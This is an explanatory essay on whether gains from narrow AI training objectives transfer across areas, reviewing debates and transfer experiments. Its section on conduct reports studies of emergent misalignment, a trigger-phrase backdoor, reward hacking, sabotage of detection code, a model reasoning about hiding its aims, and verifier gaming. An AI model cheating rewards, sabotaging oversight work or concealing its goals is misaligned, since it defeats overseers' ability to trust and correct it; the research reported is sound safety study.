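1. Someone wants to know how far away the rocks are in a photograph from Mars. The request's embedding encodes the type of task (vision), the subject (a Martian scene) and the output (a map of distances).
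2. The system looks for services with similar embeddings. This can be very fast. Drexler cites a method that picks out 100 close matches from more than ten million candidates in about a millisecond.
3. The closest service may measure distances in desert photographs. If it does the job well enough, the system uses it.
4. If it doesn't, the system can train it a little further on pictures of Mars.
5. If nothing is close, the request passes to a service that builds new services, which is slower and more expensive.

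Drexler points out that reusing a service is a form of transfer, because a service trained for one customer is also trained for everyone else with a similar task. The services he describes can also use knowledge from outside their own task. A translation service might benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry and history even if it only translates, so a narrow task can make use of a broad shared representation.

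Drexler expects the collection to grow faster and faster. He argues that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, and that AI research consists of human tasks, so advances in AI will automate AI research too. The conclusion follows, but the first premise assumes that no task will remain unautomated for lack of a usable objective. Drexler expected that defining and constructing tasks would depend on human insight for some time, and defining the task is the main difficulty in work that nobody knows how to score.

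### A few big insights or many small improvements

Progress would spread much faster if someone improved the recipe, because every area that uses it would benefit at once. How often this can happen was central to a long argument between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. It began on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the two debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Yudkowsky's institute published the exchanges in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected AI to develop roughly as industry did, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates Hanson's view with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

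In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights, each comparable to Judea Pearl's work on causality, would be enough to build a powerful mind. As evidence, he compared humans with chimpanzees. The two split about five million years ago, which he considered too short a time for evolution to add much complex machinery, and their brains have almost the same areas, but only humans do science. A modest change in brain design therefore seems to have improved human ability at nearly everything. He also noted that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

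Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because so many people do specific things there. A better-planned city in an empty desert would attract few of them. He thought a mind is similarly powerful because it contains a great deal of useful knowledge and many routines. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a single machine with a function.

Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) offers other explanations for the evidence from brains. Language allowed humans to accumulate culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough to support it and a great deal afterwards. A small change could therefore have had large effects without a much better design. Abilities could be correlated because they depend on some common resource in brain chemistry, or because able people tend to have children with each other. These explanations and Yudkowsky's are all plausible,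 and neither man proposed a test to decide between them.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson applies the argument directly to success in a single area. He recalls that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything. He says experienced researchers can list the simplifying assumptions that made a game easier than other problems. He thinks intelligence consists of many tools that are each less than fully general, and that most innovation comes in small pieces. For example, the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time, with a few modest jumps. He accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a bigger jump than usual, but sees similar ones in the previous 70 years of computing. He says examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

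The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is an obvious candidate for an advance that spreads across areas. Developers now use it for text, images and sound, so an improvement to it can help with all three. Language models also learned a huge variety of small skills from one objective, whereas Hanson's picture of separate tools would suggest building the skills one by one. In 2011, he cited Cyc, a project to collect knowledge for a machine, as an attempt to supply the content he thought was missing, though he conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast. Content did matter a great deal, but models learned it from the internet, much as Yudkowsky had imagined.

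Hanson was right about other things. He said most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the growth of language models well. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a machine in a basement, but pretraining now takes many thousands of chips.

Much of the dispute was also about whether progress spreads between teams, not just between areas. An insight could improve a system at every task and still leak to every competitor within months. In that case, Yudkowsky could be right that intelligence has general principles, and Hanson could be right that no single project would use them to get far ahead of the others.

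### How weak transfer adds up

Imagine that work is divided into 100 areas. One unit of training in any area raises a model's score there by 1 and its score in each of the other 99 areas by 0.05. If gains simply add up, different ways of training give these results:

| Training | Gain in each trained area | Gain in each untrained area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit in one area | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 units in one area | 100 | 5 |
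| 1 unit in each of 99 areas | 5.90 | 4.95 |
| 1 unit in each of 100 areas | 5.95 | (none left) |

A researcher who trained a model on one area and tested it on another would see a gain of 0.05 and might reasonably dismiss it. But one unit of training in each of the 100 areas raises every score by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and most of that gain comes from training in other areas. Weak transfer from any single area is therefore compatible with broad gains from training in many. In the third row, which bears most directly on abilities that no objective rewards, the area left out gains 4.95, about 84 per cent of what the trained areas gain.

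A simple model shows where a figure like 0.05 could come from. Let the score in each area be *s* + *k* × *a*, where *s* is a weight that all the areas share, *a* is a weight that only this area uses, and *k* is how much more the score depends on *a* than on *s*. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so a small step of size η raises *s* by η and *a* by *k*η. The trained area gains (1 + *k*²)η, while every other area gains only η, through *s*. Each other area therefore gains 1/(1 + *k*²) times as much as the trained area, which is 0.05 times as much when *k* is about 4.4. In this model, training in one area slightly raises the scores in all the others, even when performance depends mostly on specialised skill.

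If gains add linearly, variety has no special value, because 100 units of training in one area raise each of the others by 5, and one unit in each of 99 areas raises the remaining one by nearly as much, 4.95. Amodei's account of the early language models implies that variety does matter. One way to represent this is to suppose that training in an area stops helping the others after the first unit. Then 100 units in one area would raise each of the others by only 0.05, while one unit in each of 99 areas would still raise the remaining one by 4.95.

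Other departures from linearity would reduce the benefit of training in a variety of areas. If a model learns the same thing from many areas, the fiftieth adds little to what it learned from the first. Training in one area can also make a model worse at another, when the two require opposite changes to a shared weight.

Transfer is also unlikely to be even. Suppose developers can check the work in 50 of the areas and put one unit of training into each, with transfer of 0.05 between those areas but only 0.01 to the 50 they can't check. Each checkable area then gains 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 units, while each of the others gains 0.5. Every area would improve, but the gap between the two groups would widen as training continued. This resembles the pessimistic case Amodei allowed for when discussing tasks nobody can verify.

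### When narrow objectives would keep progress local

The argument that narrow training objectives produce only local progress assumes that a skill stays tied to the objective that trained it. A model that gets better at mathematics would then get better only at mathematics. If different tasks rely strongly on shared representations, this assumption is false and the conclusion doesn't follow, even if every training objective is as narrow as its critics say.

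If progress spreads through a shared method, it is confined at any given moment to the areas that have training objectives. Over several years it can spread widely, because developers keep building new objectives. Work for which nobody can build an objective stays behind, and the narrowness of training objectives would matter most there.

An objective can be narrow in what it scores or in the subjects it covers, and this difference also matters to whether progress spreads. Next-token prediction is narrow only in the first way, because its training text covers nearly everything people write about, and shared representations need that range. A reward for correct answers in mathematics is narrow in both ways. The case that progress stays local is therefore stronger for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. But both stages train the same weights. If pretraining has built structure that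 many areas use, a narrow reward that strengthens this structure could improve all of them.

Several observations would help to tell the routes apart:

| Observation | If the objective is shared | If the representation is shared | If only the method is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a copy of a model further on mathematics alone, then test it elsewhere | Gains appear when it pursues an aim that mathematics can serve | Gains appear, mostly in areas with similar structure | No gains |
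| Tell one copy of an agent only its immediate task, and another copy the wider aim as well | The copy that knows the aim draws on more of its skills | Little difference | Little difference |
| Spread the same amount of training over more areas | Little change in areas left out | Areas left out improve, if narrow practice soon runs out of shared lessons | No change in areas left out |
| Compare the date when an area gets its own objective with the date when it improves | Improvement can come first | Improvement can come first | The objective comes first |
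| Compare the practice needed to master the tenth area and the hundredth | No clear prediction | The hundredth needs less | Both need about the same |

Most of these comparisons are hard to make with released models. A developer usually changes the data, the model's size and the rewards between versions, so any of the three routes could explain a general improvement. Comparing dates requires knowing when a company first trained on a given kind of task, which companies seldom publish. Areas missing from a language model's training data are also hard to find, since pretraining covers almost everything people write about. Researchers can still take two copies of the same base model, train only one of them further in a single area, and test both in other areas.

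## What experiments show about spread

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of the same model, each in a single area. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had already learned to write out its reasoning by imitating a larger model. One copy trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and the third on 40,000 non-mathematics questions from Su and colleagues' collection of college subjects. Hu and colleagues then tested all three on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance.

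The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on the other benchmarks taken together. Its programming scores rose, but its scores on the knowledge questions fell by enough to outweigh the gain. The copy trained on programming also got worse at the knowledge questions.

Hu and colleagues think gains carry over where two areas call for similar reasoning. To measure this similarity, they had one model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step with a category such as planning, checking or considering alternatives. The mix of steps was most similar between mathematics and programming (a divergence of 0.18, where 0 means identical) and least similar between programming and the knowledge questions (0.69). This is roughly what the argument from shared representation predicts.

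The failure on knowledge questions after mathematics training is less informative than it looks, because the third copy trained directly on such questions and also got worse at them. Its reward rose by 71 per cent during training, so it learned something, but not what the medical and legal benchmarks test. A small model may not know enough medicine, and rewarding correct answers doesn't teach it the missing facts.

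The gain in mathematics was also small, which left little to transfer. If the other areas had gained a twentieth as much, as in the previous section's toy calculation, they would have risen by 0.16 points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. The small gain doesn't explain the losses in those areas, which were statistically significant. But when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a significant 1.4 points elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the changes in mathematics and elsewhere was about 5 points for both models, but it matters more to whether progress spreads that one model improved outside mathematics and the other got worse.

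### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the areas they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, while their scores on the knowledge questions fell by 0.3.

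The models varied a lot around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own areas, so there was no gain to spread. Four of the ten that improved in their own areas also improved elsewhere.

One of the largest changes also seems to come partly from how the model presented its answers. A programming model with 7 billion weights went from solving 0.5 per cent of a set of easy Python problems to 76.8 per cent. A model built for programming should solve more than one easy problem in 200 to begin with, so the earlier version was probably giving answers the grader couldn't read. The same model's score on legal questions fell from 61.7 to 17.5 per cent. The paper gives the model's overall loss outside programming as 23.3 points in one table and 38.8 in another. With outliers this large, the averages are a poor guide to what a typical model would do.

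### Rewarding answers compared with copying them

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that many had not improved in other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning tended to keep or improve their other abilities, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

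The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct final answers and trained another to imitate a larger model's solutions, using only those that reached the right answer.

| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
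|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods taught the model a great deal of mathematics, but only reinforcement learning did so without lowering its other scores. With reinforcement learning, the model's programming score rose by 10.9 points, even though the training data contained no programming.

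Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index:

relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other benchmarks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 means other scores rose by the same proportion as mathematics scores, and a negative index means they fell. On benchmarks that need little reasoning, such as the last two in the table, the index was 29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for imitation.

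A low starting score can distort the index by making the relative gain very large. The planning benchmark's rise from 10.7 to 65.4, for example, counts as 511 per cent. For reasoning outside mathematics, the printed index is 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation, but applying the paper's formula to its own scores gives about 84 and 86, which reverses the order. Without the planning benchmark, the index is 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for imitation. Reinforcement learning therefore keeps its advantage, but the spread is much weaker than the printed figures suggest. Some of the planning gain may also come from learning to answer in the required form, which a model fresh from pretraining often fails to do.

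A small gain in mathematics also distorts the index, because the index is calculated by dividing by that gain. A third copy was trained to imitate shorter solutions that skipped the long reasoning, and it learned little mathematics. Its index on the benchmarks that need little reasoning was −250, although its scores on them fell less than those of the copy whose index was −41.

Imitation may do more damage because it pulls every token towards another model's way of writing. Reinforcement learning selects among the model's own attempts, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning shifted token probabilities much less than imitation did, and that the tokens it did shift were often logical connectives such as "but" and "so". On mathematics, reinforcement learning also moved the model's internal representations less, by an average of 8.5 compared with 19.2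 for imitation. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were 36.9 and 38.2, a difference too small to explain why the scores there diverged so sharply.

The comparison complicates the claim that narrow objectives limit progress to the trained task. Rewarding the final answer helped the model's other abilities more than imitation did, even though the reward scores only one aspect of a solution and imitation scores every token.

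### What a model needs before a gain carries over

Success in training can depend on what the model could already do. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, studied this with problems about cause and effect. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Each problem described ten yes-or-no variables and the probabilities connecting them, then asked a question of one of three kinds. If the variables concerned a woman's journey to work, the questions might be:

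- **Association:** given that she was late, how likely is it that it rained?
- **Intervention:** how likely is she to be late if the city closes the main road?
- **Counterfactual:** she drove and was late, so how likely is it that she would have been late by train?

Lu and colleagues trained models on one kind of question and tested them on the others. Reinforcement learning carried over better than imitation in models with 7 billion or more weights, but not in the smallest model, which had 3 billion. Before training, that model attempted to work through the problems but rarely succeeded, and training led it to guess instead.

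The larger models learned to deal with one or two variables at a time. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, traffic is heavy with probability 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it doesn't, and the woman is late with probability 0.5 in heavy traffic and 0.1 otherwise. A model can first calculate the probability of heavy traffic, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and then the probability that she is late, 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.25. It could instead list every combination of rain and traffic, but with ten variables there can be 512 combinations, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. Working in small steps helps with all three kinds of question, which is a plausible reason for the gains to carry over.

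Answering counterfactual questions also requires a second copy of the network that represents what might have happened. Lu and colleagues saw no model attempt this, before or after training, and explaining the technique in the prompt made little difference.

The comparison is biased towards reinforcement learning, because the imitating models had to answer without writing out any working. A model with 32 billion weights, given no further training and only asked to reason, beat the trained imitator of the same size on association and intervention questions. Much of the advantage therefore came from writing out the working, which the model could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes that current methods produce no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning and that trained models stay within the limits of their base models.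 If so, most of the spread comes from the model more reliably using a habit it already had.

A habit can also disappear as soon as the problems get harder. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model with 7 billion weights the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for inputs that would produce it. For example, the function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5. If the output is 24, the first digit must have been 2 or 7 and the second 4 or 9, so 24, 29, 74 and 79 are all correct. A model can derive these digit by digit, or try one number after another until one works, which becomes impractical as the numbers get longer.

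After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90 per cent of problems with unseen functions and used derivation 85 per cent of the time. On three of four harder sets, it used derivation less than half the time and fell back on trying whole numbers, often until it ran out of space. When the functions also changed the length of the number, its accuracy dropped to 6 per cent. The training had rewarded a good method but had not trained the model to keep using it on unfamiliar problems.

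Pang and Wang then mixed in functions for which each output has exactly one possible input. These problems were not clearly harder, and they were less like the test, which asked for several answers. But they made derivation more dependable, and a model trained on the mixture used it nearly twice as often on the harder sets and solved many more of the problems. These experiments all used one family of puzzles, so they provide little evidence about spread between fields. They do show that the choice of training tasks can determine whether a skill carries over to modestly different problems, even when scores on familiar problems are the same.

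### From checkable problems to ordinary questions

Li, Pang and Yu (2026) tested how much a model's reasoning matters for questions that no program can check. In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, they had one model produce the reasoning and another write the answer. They used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights.

In mathematics, nearly all of the improvement came from using the largest model's reasoning. The smallest model scored 67.0 per cent with its own reasoning and 82.5 per cent with the largest model's. Having the largest model also write the answer added one more point. On general questions, a judge compared the answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The smallest model won 46.0 per cent of the time with its own reasoning and 56.6 per cent with the largest model's. When the largest model also wrote the answer, the win rate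 was 67.7 per cent.

Better reasoning also improved results on general questions by 10.6 points, nearly as much as the 11.1 points gained from a better writer. This result is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. But the experiment can't show how reinforcement learning affected performance on general questions, because it compares models of different sizes, which differ in much more than that training.

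In their second experiment, Li and colleagues trained models directly on general questions, using a reward model to score the responses. To find out whether the thinking or the answers had improved, they combined thinking from before training with answers from after it, and the reverse. For the smallest model, training raised the reward by 0.0340. New answers alone accounted for 0.0306 of that, and new thinking alone for 0.0007. The model had learned to write answers that scored higher, but its reasoning had barely improved. Two models from other families improved more in their thinking, though still less than in their answers.

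This matters for spread because better reasoning could help in other areas, while a style that scores well with one reward model probably won't. To address this, Li and colleagues train only the thinking at first. The model still writes an answer and receives a score for it, but training ignores the answer's tokens, so the score can rise only if the thinking improves. They report that this improved both the thinking and the answers on several benchmarks.

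*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also finds that models trained to reason only on checkable problems do not generalise well to ordinary conversation. Training models to think before answering varied everyday requests, with a reward model scoring the responses, raised conversation scores by 3 to 7 points more than the usual preference training. It also added 1 to 3 points on other tasks, including creative writing and general knowledge, a less familiar case of training on a broad, inexact reward improving other abilities.

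### Training on several areas at once

Developers train large models on many areas together, and training in one area could help or hurt performance in the others. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes experiments with five areas and a model with 4 billion weights. The model first learned to imitate 14 million examples, mostly code, conversation, mathematics and science. Separate copies then each received reinforcement learning in one area, and another copy received it in all five. The table shows how many points the scores changed from before reinforcement learning.

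| Area of training | Contest mathematics | Programming | Graduate science | Following instructions | Using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +21.6 | +3.7 | +15.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Programming | +5.6 | +9.1 | +3.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Science | +8.7 | +1.7 | +11.1 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions | +11.8 | +4.9 | +6.9 | +21.1 | +0.5 |
| Using tools | +1.6 | +7.0 | +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.1 |
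| All five | +25.2 | +7.3 | +10.9 | +22.8 | +10.7 |

Training on mathematics, programming or science raised scores in the other two subjects as well. Training on mathematics even raised the science score by more than training on science did, probably because the science benchmark depends heavily on calculation. More surprisingly, rewarding a model for following instructions, such as keeping to a required format, raised its contest mathematics score by 11.8 points. The model probably learned little mathematics from this, but it may have become better at finishing its answers and stating them clearly, which would raise scores on almost any test.

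Training on any one of the other areas changed the tool-use score by no more than 0.6 points, even though the same training brought large gains elsewhere. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes this to the lack of tool calls and repeated exchanges in the other areas' training. Once the model trained on tool use as well, the other areas helped a little, and the copy trained on all five areas scored 1.6 points higher than the one trained on tool use alone. So an area can need its own objective before progress elsewhere helps it.

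Joint training also did as well overall as training five specialists and combining them, using 58 per cent of the computing time. But it damaged the model's ability to read its own reasoning and judge whether the answer was right, which no reward measured. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored an average of 83.3 on this task. The specialist in tools improved to 91.1, while the model trained on all five areas fell to 58.1. This fits the earlier concern about omitted parts of a goal, though nobody showed that checking and solving competed for a limited resource.

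Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues reported similar benefits from variety in *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025), a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics mixed with questions from many other subjects, in formats that allowed the answers to be checked. They reported gains over the same model before this training of 30.1 per cent on a mathematics benchmark and 12.8 per cent on a broad exam called MMLU-Pro. Part of these gains would come from reinforcement learning of any kind, so the figures overstate what the mixing contributed.

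Training on a mixture doesn't always help. When Hu and colleagues trained their small model on a third of each of their three datasets, it gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on the knowledge questions. They hadn't tried to find a good mixture, and their model was smaller and had learned its reasoning from another model. These experiments suggest that training in one area usually improves performance in others that use similar reasoning, but that the size of the effect, and sometimes whether it helps or hurts, depends on the model and the mixture.

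### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied this pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second combination that explains the most of what remains. The first was close to a measure of overall ability, with nearly every benchmark counting in the same direction. The second separated models that were strong at long tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and interpreting images. This profile is typical of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the joke in the title.

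A common factor in scores doesn't show that progress in one area brings progress in the others, because it would appear even if nothing transferred. Suppose that a laboratory releases three models and trains each one separately on mathematics and law. The first model gets 10 units of training in each area, the second gets 20 and the third gets 30. If each unit adds one point in its own area and nothing in the other, the models score 10, 20 and 30 in both areas, so the scores correlate perfectly without any transfer.

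A model that scores higher than another in one subject can also score lower in a second, even when training in each subject helps with the other. Suppose one model gets 10 units of training in mathematics and 2 in law, while another gets 2 and 10. If each unit adds 1 point in its own subject and 0.05 in the other, the first model scores 10.1 in mathematics and 2.5 in law, and the second scores 2.5 and 10.1.

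Real laboratories resemble the first case, because they usually give a newer model more data, computing power and training tasks in many areas at once. Epoch's second factor suggests that the developer's choices matter, since a model can be ahead in one group of tasks and behind in another.

### When a narrow lesson changes conduct

Training can also spread dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, sometimes surprisingly broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned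 answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

The most informative control used the same flawed code, but the user said he needed it for a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become misaligned. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant writing the code, not on the code alone. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a certain phrase. The trained model gave misaligned answers only when that phrase appeared, so an ordinary safety test without it would have missed the misalignment.

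One explanation is that many different changes to the weights would lower the loss on these examples. The model could learn to put flaws in code and leave everything else alone. It could also become more inclined to act like someone who means harm, which would make flawed code more likely along with many other behaviors. Gradient descent may make the second change more easily because the model has already learned a good deal about malicious people from pretraining on human text. Nothing in the loss prevents this change, because the examples don't include questions about other subjects, such as the model's view of humanity.

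Later experiments supported this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same effect after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and in some experiments up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. They also produced the effect by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, which suggests that the earlier training had changed which persona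 the model adopted more than it had destroyed anything.

These researchers all deliberately chose bad training material. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether ordinary training could have the same effect by accident. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, as when a program exits early with a code that the test software treats as success. The Anthropic team gave a pretrained model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that were known to be vulnerable to them.

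The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests of conduct that the reward had never covered. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. Standard preference training on conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but the model remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

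Three measures reduced the problem: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the last method, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but the misalignment that had spread to other behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the security class, the same actions affected the model's other behaviour differently once they no longer implied bad intentions.

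The experiment used documents and tasks chosen to make cheating likely, so its rates aren't an estimate of how often ordinary training has this result. It does show that rewarding a model for passing tests can change how the model treats the people it works for. The previous sections mainly described narrow objectives as leaving other things unchanged or sacrificing them for the reward. In this experiment, behaviour that the objective omitted got worse, even though a model could have cheated on every test without sabotaging anyone's work.

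Training on 6,000 code samples can change a model's attitude to humanity because the model can already play a villain, and the training only has to make that behaviour more likely. Training on 40,000 mathematics problems can't improve its medical knowledge because that would require new facts. Improved reasoning seems to fall between the two, since it draws on habits that the model has but doesn't yet apply reliably.

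### How far the results apply to frontier systems

Most of the controlled studies of ability used open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, because researchers can train those themselves. Companies train the leading commercial models for much longer and on many more kinds of task. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) tested two kinds of problem, mainly on one 7-billion-weight model, and warns that its conclusions may not hold for other tasks, model families or sizes.

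The evidence on model size is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that gains carried over better in larger models. Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing larger and smaller versions of the released models, but they had only four families, and the larger version in one family was built on a different base model. *LUMOS* (October 2026) reports that the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation narrows considerably at 32 billion weights, and that its benefits are smaller in programming. It suggests that reinforcement learning builds reasoning ability in small models but mainly helps larger ones find a correct answer in fewer attempts. If that pattern continues, experiments on small models would overstate how much the choice of training method matters for frontier models.

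A model's starting point may matter as much as its size. Huan and colleagues' model came straight from pretraining and gained 26 points in mathematics on average, while Hu and colleagues' model, which had already learned to reason, gained 3. A frontier model in 2026 has had far more training than either, so one more set of mathematics problems should change it less. But its developer also trains it on a wide variety of tasks, and *To Mix or To Merge* and Pang and Wang found the most encouraging results with that kind of training. The small studies are therefore better evidence about which factors matter, such as variety, similar reasoning and initial competence, than about how large the effects would be in a frontier model.

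The findings on conduct require less extrapolation to real systems, because Betley and colleagues used a leading model of the time and Anthropic used its own training tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) compares released models on puzzles whose solution is a general logical rule. Models trained on verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, sometimes listed the individual cases in a form that looked like a rule, which satisfied the checker without solving the puzzle. They did so more often on harder puzzles and when they had more computing power for reasoning. GPT-4 and a reasoning model trained without such rewards did not do this. The models differ in many ways besides their rewards, and the comparison doesn't test whether the shortcuts spread to other behaviour.

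To test spread directly in a frontier model, a laboratory would have to leave one area out of a large training run and compare the result with a model trained on every area. That would be expensive and produce a model that was worse at something customers want. A cheaper option would be for the laboratory to hold back only the rewards for one kind of work, such as tool use or legal drafting, until late in training, and publish the model's scores in that area from before and after the rewards were added. This would cost little extra because laboratories already measure their models at many points during training.
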